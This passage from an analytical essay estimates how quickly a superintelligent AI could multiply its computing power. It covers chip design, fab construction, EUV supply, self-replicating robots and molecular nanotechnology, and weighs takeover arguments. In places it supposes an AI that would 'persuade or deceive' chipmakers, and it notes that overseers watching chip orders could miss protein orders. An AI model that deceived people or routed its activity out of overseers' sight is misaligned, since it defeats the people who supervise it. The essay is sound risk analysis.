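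Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less convincing for chips. Researchers on the Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, which supports the idea that clever people attack whatever is slowing them down. But the project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year plan, and the researchers gained speed by measuring faster rather than measuring less. The other example is general relativity, which was not tested on new data for eight years. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this delay did little harm, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. There may be no such existing observation against which to check predictions about a material that no fab has used before.

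The etching game gives some direct evidence of how much money knowledge and calculation can save. Six engineers with doctorates played, along with three algorithms for Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose the most promising next trial. The algorithms had no built-in knowledge of plasma, and they beat the best engineer in only 13 of their 300 games. Senior engineers needed about half as much money as junior ones to make the same progress. The best results came when the top engineer started and an algorithm finished, which cut the typical cost to $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone.

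A superintelligence would know more than the senior engineers and calculate better than the algorithms, so it could probably cut the cost by much more than half. But the game covered only one step and left out the unplanned variation of real wafers and machines. It also measured money rather than time. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, while the engineers submitted four on average, so a cheaper search could still take as many rounds. Kanarik and colleagues expect that process engineers will always need some new data close to the target, where the settings affect one another in complicated ways.

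### What simulation can replace

If a simulation could predict yield accurately, most test wafers would be unnecessary. The Samsung engineer lists this first among the developments that would change their mind about how much AI could speed up chip manufacturing, but thinks it implausible, partly because of quantum effects in very small transistors. Physicists know the equations for these effects. Solving them takes an enormous amount of computing, but a superintelligence might find much better shortcuts, so this reason is weaker than it sounds. A simulation would probably still need measurements of the actual machines and materials, since a perfect simulation of a clean chamber would not predict what happens in a dirty one.

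Predicting yield also requires very high precision. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 per cent of dies unharmed, and the faults were independent, only 37 per cent of dies would survive all 1,000 steps. At 99.99 per cent per step, 90 per cent would survive. A simulation too imprecise to distinguish these two cases would be of little use for predicting yield, though it could still help engineers choose what to try next.

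Today's models are mostly at that second level. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shapes that etching produces, describes an earlier neural network whose predictions of one kind of etching error were off by just under 15 per cent on average. Processes also change over time. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review of defects in the light-sensitive coating used in EUV lithography, calls for AI systems that detect slow drifts as they happen, because fixed settings go out of date. A simulation would also go out of date unless somebody kept measuring the process.

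Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team includes employees of Nvidia and Intel, are more optimistic. In *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, they argue that progress in chips will increasingly depend on how much physical testing "virtual evidence" can replace. For example, AI can already estimate the state of a wafer from a machine's sensors, which reduces the need for split lots. It has also helped to choose the chemistry of an etching bath with far fewer trials than usual. But they say that this does not replace manufacturing, and they would still use wafers to calibrate the models and check their predictions. Their article argues for a direction of research and does not estimate how much sooner a complete process would be ready.

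AI helps most where each experiment is short. In an automated laboratory, an AI chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe such a loop, which picks the conditions for depositing thin films with particular properties. If depositing and measuring a film took an hour, the laboratory could run 24 rounds a day. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) applies the same optimisation method as in the etching game to the lasers that cut wafers into dies. Several of the researchers work for a company that makes chip-packaging equipment.

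A superintelligence with such a laboratory might discover a better material within days. It would then need complete runs through a fab to find out whether the material survived the hundreds of later steps in a real process.

The Samsung engineer would also reconsider if automation had eliminated physical trial and error in a comparably complex field, such as aircraft or drugs. The closest example Yudkowsky and Soares give is AI that learns to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. But a robot that steps slightly wrong can correct itself on the next step, while a fab may not discover a mistake until hundreds of process steps later, when the wafer is already ruined.

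A superintelligence might need less than one to two years. The Samsung engineer was considering AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, which is much less capable than a superintelligence. If a superintelligence needed only two complete rounds, they would take about eight months at the normal pace, or three months if every wafer were rushed through as a hot lot in about 45 days. Both estimates hold only if the new process runs on machines the fab already has, the first round reveals nearly everything that is wrong, and the fab's owner hands over its recipes and sets aside expensive machines for the experiments. The AI would have to persuade or deceive the people at TSMC, Samsung or Intel who would need to agree to this, as well as the staff of its own laboratory.

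## More factories, and hardware made without them

An AI could order a few thousand better chips from an existing fab. To get millions, it would have to take capacity from other customers or pay someone to build new fabs. The Samsung engineer estimates that an advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build.

### Building and equipping a fab

Build times differ widely between countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs and found that they took an average of 682 days from breaking ground to production, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives averages for the 2010s alone. The last column of the table also includes time for permits and design. Its figures come from Semiconductor Digest and from *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and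 construction* by Exyte, a company that builds fabs.

| Place | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010s | Recent, including permits and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 736 days | 918 days | 38 months |
| Europe | – | – | 34 months |
| China | – | 675 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days | 19 to 20 months |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – |
| Japan | 584 days | – | – |

An American fab takes nearly twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one. Both use much the same machines, so physics can't explain most of the difference. Permits, contracts and inexperience probably account for it. Samsung's Texas fab, for instance, was delayed because the company had not received a subsidy. A superintelligence could help with all of this, but it might save more time by building in Taiwan. Getting below Taiwan's 19 months would be harder. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, so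 even an instant-setting mix would save only weeks.

Machines account for more than 80 per cent of a fab's cost, according to Exyte, so construction that costs twice as much in the West raises the total by only about 20 per cent. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 machines, which need an average of 50 connections each to power, gases, water and other supplies, or about 100,000 in total. Workers can't install the machines until the cleanroom is ready, though the owner can order them years earlier.

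Once a fab is fully equipped, its staff still have to learn to make chips there. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* estimated that if TSMC equipped its third Arizona fab by late 2027, trial production could begin in 2028 and volume production in 2029.

Staffing is probably a smaller obstacle. The Samsung engineer says entry-level technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks, though full qualification takes two years. The engineer also expects AI to be good at teaching them.

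Electricity could be a bigger constraint. A large fab can draw about 100 megawatts, but running the chips it makes takes far more. Suppose a fab processes 30,000 wafers a month and gets 60 chips like Jalapeño from each. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including the host computers, each month's chips would need 2.25 gigawatts, roughly what two large nuclear reactors produce. An AI that built fabs without also building power stations would end up with chips it couldn't run.

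### Why EUV machines are scarce

Most advanced fabs depend on EUV machines, which cost about $300 million and weigh 180 tonnes each. The Samsung engineer's analysis gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, but only the yearly figure is right. ASML's *Financial performance* records 44 EUV machines sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30 per cent in 2027, and was looking into adding another 30 per cent in 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

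By October, ASML was saying that even this would not fully meet demand, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Customers had already ordered nearly all of the 2027 machines. Some wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The plans also allow for Terafab, the fab that Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

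ASML can't expand alone, since suppliers provide about 80 per cent of the materials and parts in its machines by value. ASML's *Strategic report* states that the capacity of one supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, limits how many lithography systems ASML can produce. Zeiss is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and makes them at a few sites. Many other parts also have only one supplier, and waiting times for components have grown as the machines have become more complex. Engineers who understand the technology are scarce, and ASML can rarely hire them from other industries.

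The Samsung engineer gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine, including four to five months of assembly, and doubts that AI could shorten it much. But ASML can increase output by building more machines at once. If each takes five months to assemble, producing 65 a year requires about 27 in assembly at any time. With 83 in assembly, ASML could produce 200 a year without building any of them faster. It would need three times as many mirrors, clean halls and trained assemblers, and its suppliers would need more polishing machines and floor space. These take time to set up, so an AI that began the expansion today would get few extra EUV machines for a year or two, but might get a great many after that.

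Upgrading existing machines is a quicker way to raise output. ASML's current standard model prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and the company has been upgrading older machines in customers' fabs. ASML (2026) says that many upgrades are now mostly software and take up little machine time. A superintelligence could work on such software immediately, but it would need ASML's cooperation, and the gains would stop once the light source or moving stages reached their limits.

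### The Samsung engineer's growth estimate

The engineer considered how fast advanced chip capacity would grow if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The baseline is 14 per cent a year, which SEMI, the industry's trade association, forecasts for processes of 7 nanometres and below. The engineer expects AI to raise that rate by 20 to 30 per cent, to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent a year. Over three years, capacity would grow at most 1.65-fold instead of 1.48-fold, so the AI's owner would have only about 11 per cent more capacity than without it.

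This estimate of 20 to 30 per cent already allows for capable humanoid robots. It is ultimately a guess, as the engineer says. The engineer has worked in fabs for more than three years and has good reasons for thinking the obstacles are mostly physical, but doesn't derive the estimate from those reasons.

The baseline looks too low for the current boom. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. If all of them are still running, and ASML delivers 65, 85 and 110 more over the next three years, the total will reach 560. That is growth of about 23 per cent a year, faster than the engineer expected even with AI. Counting machines is a crude measure of capacity. It ignores that newer models are faster, which raises capacity, and that newer processes use EUV for more layers, which lowers it. With this baseline, the same 20 to 30 per cent boost would give growth of 28 to 30 per cent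 a year, and capacity would grow about 2.1- to 2.2-fold in three years, compared with 1.9-fold without the boost.

So correcting the baseline doesn't change the conclusion much. The assumptions about robots and lithography matter more.

One thing that would change the engineer's mind is ASML going from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The plans ASML's people have made would take it to about 110. Some wartime industries have expanded much faster. American shipyards took about 230 days to build each of the first Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Within about two years they had cut the average to around six weeks, mainly by welding together large prefabricated sections. But Liberty ships had a deliberately simple design that many yards could build, while EUV mirrors are complex and only one company knows how to make them.

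The engineer also assumes that no other way of printing fine patterns will appear, but some alternatives already exist. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by exposing the critical layers several times, which adds steps and lowers yields. Electron beams can draw fine patterns directly on a wafer without a mask, but slowly. The fast mask-drawing machine described earlier takes about 10 hours to cover an area about a fifth the size of a wafer. At that rate it would need some 50 hours to draw one layer on one wafer, which makes it over 10,000 times slower than an EUV machine. That might be fast enough for an AI that wanted a handful of experimental chips, but it would be too slow for one that wanted to fill a data centre.

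If a superintelligence invented something better, the history of ASML's newest machines suggests how long it could take to turn it into a product. These High-NA machines use larger optics to print finer patterns with the same kind of light. The programme began more than ten years ago, and Intel started using the machines in production only in 2026. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*. Some of the later dates reflect customers' choices about cost. Much of the development time went into design work that a superintelligence could do quickly, and the rest went into making and testing optics that nobody had made before.

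### Robots that build factories and more robots

The engineer expects little from humanoid robots because wafers already move through advanced fabs automatically. People mainly repair and maintain the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fab owners would test robots for months before trusting them with this work. Technicians are also quick to train, so they don't hold back production.

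That is a good argument about robots inside a fab, but it applies less to robots that do everything else, such as mining the raw materials, putting up the building, making the EUV machines and making more robots. Forethought argues that these robots would multiply, because twice as many could build twice as many more. If they also improved robot technology, each doubling of the workforce would more than double its output. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, but Forethought points out that innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages.

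The speed of growth depends on how long the robots take to double in number. Ten thousand suitable robots that doubled every six months would become a million after about three years and four months, and ten million after five years. If they doubled once a year, both would take twice as long. Either way, the first few doublings would add little, since going from 10,000 robots to 40,000 wouldn't noticeably change the world's chip output. People would also have to build the first 10,000.

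The doubling time also has to include the time needed to make the robots' parts, such as motors, magnets, batteries and chips. If robots can assemble robots in a week but have to wait for people to supply the magnets, their number grows only as fast as the supply of magnets. Chips are a harder problem, because making them requires the fabs that the robots are meant to build. The robots could start with existing supplies of chips, since a robot needs far fewer advanced chips than a data centre does. But fast growth can continue only if robots take over nearly all the work in the supply chain, including work that today depends on the skill of a few people at Zeiss.

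The engineer's and Forethought's views are therefore both plausible, but over different periods. In the first two or three years, robots would probably add little to the supply of advanced chips. Over ten years, robots that build more robots could push growth far above a forecast of 18 per cent a year. The early years matter most to the claim that an AI could act before people respond. The engineer notes that construction sites and equipment orders would be visible years before they had much effect. A rapidly growing number of robots would also be hard to hide.

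### Drexler's molecular machines

A superintelligence might avoid the chip industry by designing machines the size of molecules, which would build computers directly from simple chemicals. Living cells already contain molecular machines made of proteins. In a 1981 paper, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that, as a first step, people could learn to design new proteins and use them as machine parts, then build a second generation of machines from tougher materials.

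In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described what the later generations might look like. In a process he called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would press a reactive molecule against the object under construction, so that a chemical bond formed at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react where they happen to meet. A factory with vast numbers of these arms could build almost any stable structure whose assembly the designers could break down into steps, including more factories. Drexler calculated that such a factory could double its productive capacity in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate, one gram of machinery would become a tonne in 20 doublings, or about 56 hours. Mechanical computers built the same way, with logic gates made of sliding molecular rods, would carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power.

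If these figures are right, the physical delays in chipmaking would shrink from months to days once the first factory existed. Drexler based the figures on established physics and standard engineering calculations, but nobody has built any of the main components.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley objected that a chemical reaction involves many nearby atoms besides the two that join, so a machine would have to control all of them. He argued that there isn't room for that many "fingers", because the fingers are also made of atoms, and that an atom would often stick to the finger that carried it. One machine placing a billion atoms a second would also need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything, so the proposal depends on machines that copy themselves.

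Drexler replied, in an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, that his proposal had never involved fingers that hold individual atoms. Each arm would carry a whole reactive molecule, whose shape and chemistry would control the reaction, much as in an enzyme. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as crystalline silicon. This objection applies to the protein machines that are supposed to build Drexler's later machines, but not to the later machines themselves, which would use neither enzymes nor water. To get from wet proteins to dry, rigid machinery, one kind of chemistry has to produce tools for the other, and neither man described that step in enough detail to settle the matter.

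Experiments have weakened Smalley's first objection. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle that can sense and move single atoms, to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom. They needed only one tip and no extra fingers. But they worked on a very cold metal surface in a vacuum and made one small molecule at a time. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the wider proposal in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing might achieve.

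### Yudkowsky's version

Drexler expected people to develop the technology over decades. Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a superintelligence could do it much faster. It would design proteins that assembled themselves into a first, crude molecular machine, and persuade or pay people who have ordinary laboratory equipment to make them. That machine would build a better one, and so on, until the AI no longer needed human help. Yudkowsky offers this as one example, and adds that a smarter mind might find a better way.

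*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* agrees that a sudden, enormous gain in hardware would probably require nanotechnology, since new processors take months or years to arrive, but it calls nanotechnology "probably mostly a pipe dream". It argues that cells are already nanoscale robots that operate close to the physical limits for tasks such as copying themselves, so improving them in one respect would make them worse in another. On this view, practical nanotechnology would resemble biology, and the computers it produced would resemble brains in vats, using little energy but taking years to train.

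The post makes a good case that cells are efficient, but a less convincing one that the best molecular computers would have to be like brains. Evolution could use only materials that grow in water at body temperature and designs that it could reach in small steps. Silicon chips are free of both limits and run far faster than neurons, but they use more energy. The post predicts this kind of trade-off, but an AI in a hurry might accept it.

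### Which steps people have shown

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began with an AI that could work out how proteins fold, which was then a famous unsolved problem. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins with high accuracy. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because it didn't take a superintelligence. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades, and no such collection exists for the molecular machines that the scenario's later steps require.

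People can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. David Baker's group at the University of Washington made the first one with an entirely new fold in 2003, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Researchers still have to test many candidates. Baker's group used its program RFdiffusion to design proteins that would bind to chosen targets, and about 19 per cent of those tested did. The group has since designed working enzymes, though natural ones are usually faster. In 2022 it made a protein axle that fits into a protein ring, but the axle has no motor to drive it and heat jostles it at random.

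| Step | How far people have got |
|---|---|
| Predict how a protein folds | Largely solved for single proteins |
| Design a new protein with a chosen shape | Routine, with laboratory testing |
| Design protein machines with powered moving parts | Early, simple examples |
| Bond a single molecule at a chosen spot | Done, slowly, on special surfaces |
| Build varied products with a programmable molecular machine | Primitive examples outside living cells |
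| Build a non-living machine that fully copies itself from simple chemicals | Not shown |
| Build a useful computer with molecular machines | Not shown |

The fifth step shows how large the gaps are. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecular machine that moved along a track and joined three amino acids in a set order. It took hours to form each bond. Ribosomes, which join amino acids in cells, form several bonds every second, but cells don't make transistors.

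The experiments closest to molecular chipmaking combine biology with ordinary tools. In 2020 researchers used folded DNA to line up carbon nanotubes about 10 nanometres apart, and built transistors from nanotubes arranged this way, but they still needed conventional equipment to add the metal contacts. Circuits made of DNA can calculate, but one took hours to find the square roots of small numbers. A superintelligence could presumably design much better ones, though molecules drifting in water seem unlikely ever to compete with a chip on speed.

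### Organisms instead of assemblers

Another version of the idea avoids Drexler's hardest steps by starting with engineered organisms. An AI might design swarms of creatures about the size of fruit flies that could join into larger bodies and do the work of diggers, trucks and chemical plants. Specialised machines would still make the chips, but the organisms would supply the labour and materials to build those machines.

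Living things multiply fast enough. If each generation took two weeks and multiplied the swarm a hundredfold, one kilogram of insects would become a million tonnes in about nine weeks. But the AI would have to supply them with several million tonnes of food, and a swarm that large would be visible from far away.

Designing such creatures is far beyond current biology. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium that ran on a synthetic genome, but its scientists had copied nearly all of that genome from a natural one. In 2016 they cut a bacterium down to 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did. A superintelligence would understand more from the same data, but it would probably still need experiments to learn everything it needed to know about those genes. The organisms would also replace only the robots of the previous scenario, so the AI would still need lithography machines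 and a working fab to make better chips.

Experiments in biology are much shorter than experiments in a fab. Many bacteria grow overnight, and a laboratory can often make and test a new protein within two weeks, while a wafer takes months. Twenty rounds of protein experiments would therefore take about nine months. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would need twenty rounds to reach a useful molecular machine, or three, or whether chemistry would make it impossible. If it needed only a few, the small group could miss the whole project by watching the AI's orders for chips and not its orders for proteins.

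## How fast the whole cycle could run

A superintelligence could start on better designs, new processes and more fabs all on the first day, while also improving its own software. Progress in one would help with the others. How much this sped up the whole cycle would depend partly on whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find.

### Forethought's three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought paper, describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, with the three-month training delay described earlier. In the chip technology loop, AI improves designs and processes, then waits for existing fabs to make the chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs, which takes longest. *The industrial explosion* predicts a stage before the robots in which AI directs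 human workers and makes ordinary ones nearly as productive as the best. That stage could start soon because it requires no new machines, but there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Forethought compares the loops by how each changes effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Doubling the number of chips, doubling their performance, or halving the computing that software needs would each double effective compute.

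The paper puts the chance that each loop would accelerate without help from the other two at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, and Forethought's estimates vary a little. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives software about 60 per cent.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots and factories can do roughly twice as much building, even if nobody invents anything. But if the world's stock of fabs doubled in four years, then in three and a half, then in three, the loop would be accelerating but still too slow to help an AI that had to act within a year.

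### When research speeds itself up

Forethought's test for acceleration is whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Let E be all the research done so far and P the computing power that a dollar buys. If each doubling of E produces r doublings of P, then

P = Eʳ

Now suppose that AIs do all the research, on a fixed budget of chips that they replace whenever better ones appear. The amount of research they do each month is proportional to P, so with suitable units

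dE/dt = P = Eʳ

If r is 2, doubling total research makes chips four times as good. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the AIs do it four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, chips become only 1.4 times as good, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Moravec's model in which speed grows as the square of knowledge has r = 2, and his ordinary exponential model has r = 1.

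| r | Gain in chips per doubling of research | Time for the next doubling of research, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2× | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.3× | 0.87 times as long |
| 2 | 4× | half as long |
| 5 | 32× | a sixteenth as long |

Forethought estimates that r has been about 5 for chip technology, far above both the threshold of 1 and its median estimate of 1.2 for software.

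Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate together. If r were 0.6 for both software and chips, and the AIs split their time evenly between them, each doubling of research would produce 1.2 doublings of effective compute.

As shown earlier, a fixed physical delay stops growth from becoming infinite, but a high r makes the gain with each delay very large. Once AIs do most of the research, the total number of doublings grows roughly r-fold with each delay. With r at 5, one doubling would become five after the next delivery of chips and 25 after the following one. Twenty-five doublings is a 34-million-fold gain, so either this estimate of r doesn't apply to an AI in this position or the loop would soon reach limits set by the laws of physics.

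### One history, two conclusions

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used the same industry as an example of research getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they found that doubling chip density on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Even a small decline in returns becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. Thorstad accepts that AIs would be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but says the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on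 them.

The two sides agree about what happened. Thorstad dates the 18-fold rise to the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21.5 times in that period, a gain of about three million. An 18-fold rise in research is about 4.2 doublings, and 21.5 divided by 4.2 is 5.1, which is almost exactly Forethought's r. (Forethought counts all past research and Bloom and colleagues count yearly effort, but in a field that grows steadily the two rise at the same rate.)

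They draw different conclusions because they have different researchers in mind. The industry had to hire 18 times as many people to keep up the same percentage growth, because better chips don't create more human engineers. AI researchers, however, become more numerous or faster when chips improve. If their number had risen in line with chip density, it would have grown three-million-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but progress can still accelerate if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

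An AI might not get five doublings for each doubling of its thinking. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That spending paid for laboratories, machines and test wafers as well as thinking, so an AI that multiplied only the thinking would increase only one of the inputs behind those gains. Over those 43 years, the industry could also learn from each generation of chips before designing the next. A million AIs working at once could not use results that the fab had not yet produced.

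Past returns may not last, either. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which had been growing faster and faster. The model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, r for chips has to fall as they approach physical limits.

Thorstad's last objection is that computing power and intelligence are different things. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess example is weaker than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. The chip loop also doesn't require smarter AI researchers, since it works if better chips run more of them. But Thorstad's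 objection is a reason not to assume that an AI with a thousand times the computing power would be a thousand times better at finding new ideas.

### How far chips are from the physical limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information has a minimum cost in energy. The laws of physics don't destroy information, so a computer that erases a bit has to pass it to its surroundings, as heat. The minimum is

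E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature it comes to about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, according to *Dissipative Learning* (2026).

Shan and colleagues give a peak rate for Jalapeño's second version of 13.4 petaFLOP/s, or 13.4 million billion operations a second, on 4-bit numbers. At its rated 700 watts, each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 18 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

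The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases several bits. If a circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and keeps only the result, the inputs can't be recovered, because 2 times 6 is also 12. An operation that takes in two numbers and keeps only one erases about as many bits as a number contains, plus a few from intermediate steps. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows ten erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The same reasoning gives about five for Jalapeño's 4-bit numbers, which reduces the gap from a factor of 18 million to about 3.6 million. Forethought's calculation for typical chips also leaves a gap of a little over six orders of magnitude.

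Ordinary chips can't get near Landauer's limit. They store each bit as electric charge, and *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) finds that erasing one uses far more energy than the limit, largely because the charge has to drain away. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the unavoidable energy use of CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all chips today, and gives a best estimate of at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Jalapeño's peak rate works out at 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so it could improve by a factor of about 245, or eight doublings. Forethought accepts a similar figure for current kinds of chip, and its figure of six orders of magnitude assumes a different technology.

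Jacob Cannell, the engineer who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, thinks there is even less room to improve energy efficiency. In *Brain Efficiency*, he points out that a switch running on Landauer's minimum energy would give the wrong answer about half the time. A reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much. Wires use additional energy, since each tiny segment loses some whenever a signal passes. By this estimate, the graphics processors of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and probably closer to one.

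DaemonicSigil's LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied that these are limits of engineering. Holding a bit reliably does take a lot of energy, but a better-designed circuit could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Cannell answered that conventional chips waste all of this energy and that hardly anyone is working on the alternatives, but agreed that the claim should say "conventional" computers.

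The two sides roughly agree about conventional chips but disagree about how soon anyone could build something else. One candidate is reversible computing, in which circuits keep enough information to run backwards. These circuits erase almost nothing, so Landauer's limit barely applies to them. Cannell expects them to be slower, larger and more sensitive to noise, with unsolved problems in keeping their parts synchronized. A superintelligence might solve the design problems by thinking, but it would still need a new manufacturing process, and probably new materials, to make the first useful chip.

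*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer can reach Landauer's limit only by working infinitely slowly, and that faster operations use more energy. The last few orders of magnitude of energy efficiency would therefore do more to let an AI run many copies of itself than to make each copy think faster.

Conventional chips would reach their limit after eight doublings. That would take four years at one doubling every six months, the rate in the earlier example with instant thinking, or twelve years at today's pace of one every 18 months. After that, the AI could still run more chips. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025, so their share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power could increase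 the total supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another nine orders of magnitude. These are estimates of how far growth could eventually go, and most of it would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

### The delays side by side

The table combines the delays from the last three sections. The second column assumes that all the work before manufacture happens instantly and the factories run normally. The third also assumes that the AI pays for priority and skips the tests it can do without.

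| Change | Today's pace | Instant thinking, normal factories | Instant thinking, rushed factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process | 29 months | 13 months | 2 to 4 months |
| New process in an existing fab | 12 to 24 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| New fab | 23 to 44 months | 23 to 26 months | no good estimate |

The figures for a new design cover the time until the first chips are in use. They are based on Jalapeño's schedule, except in the rushed case, which allows time for masks, a hot lot and packaging. The figures for a new process cover only the time needed to remove faults, up to finished wafers. The faster ones assume that the AI needs just two rounds of experiments and that the fab already has the right machines. The figures for a new fab add four to six months for making the first chips to the building times given earlier, which range from 19–20 months in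 Taiwan to 38 months in the United States. The instant-thinking figure assumes that every country could build as fast as Taiwan, which gives a total of 23 to 26 months.

The work can overlap, so an AI that started everything at once would need less time than the sum of the rows. OpenAI already overlaps its chip generations. In August 2026, before it had deployed any Jalapeño chips, it said a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. Within a year, an AI that rushed everything might get through three to six rounds of new designs and one or two new processes, but it would have no new fabs.

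How much an AI gained would depend on how much each generation of hardware improved. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems when each ran at full capacity. When answering a single user quickly, it produced text 2.7 to 4.1 times as fast, which is closer to what an AI would want if it was trying to think faster. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but consider Blackwell an unfair comparison, since Jalapeño uses newer memory and its real competitor is Nvidia's Rubin. By their figures, Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system. One generation of hardware can therefore bring anything from less than one doubling to more than two, though the larger gain comes partly from changes to the system around the chip.

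Even large efficiency gains would add little computing power if the AI could get only a few chips. The 1,500 or so Jalapeño-sized chips in a hot lot would draw about 1.9 megawatts, including their host computers. If three rushed designs in a row each doubled efficiency, the last lot would do as much work as 15 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. A 32-fold improvement would raise that to 60 megawatts, still less than the 100 megawatts that OpenAI is targeting next for Jalapeño alone. The AI would have to get close to the conventional limit before a single hot lot could do more work than a large data centre of today's chips.

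The rushed column shows how soon an AI could test a design or run a few very fast copies of itself. To multiply its total computing power, it would usually need hundreds or thousands of wafers, along with memory, packaging and data-centre space. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. Better chips would ease that shortage because a laboratory could replace old ones without a new power supply, but it would need enough to fill the building.

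### Doing without new chips

An AI could avoid all these delays by getting more out of the chips it already had. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. These AIs could improve neural network designs, training methods and data.

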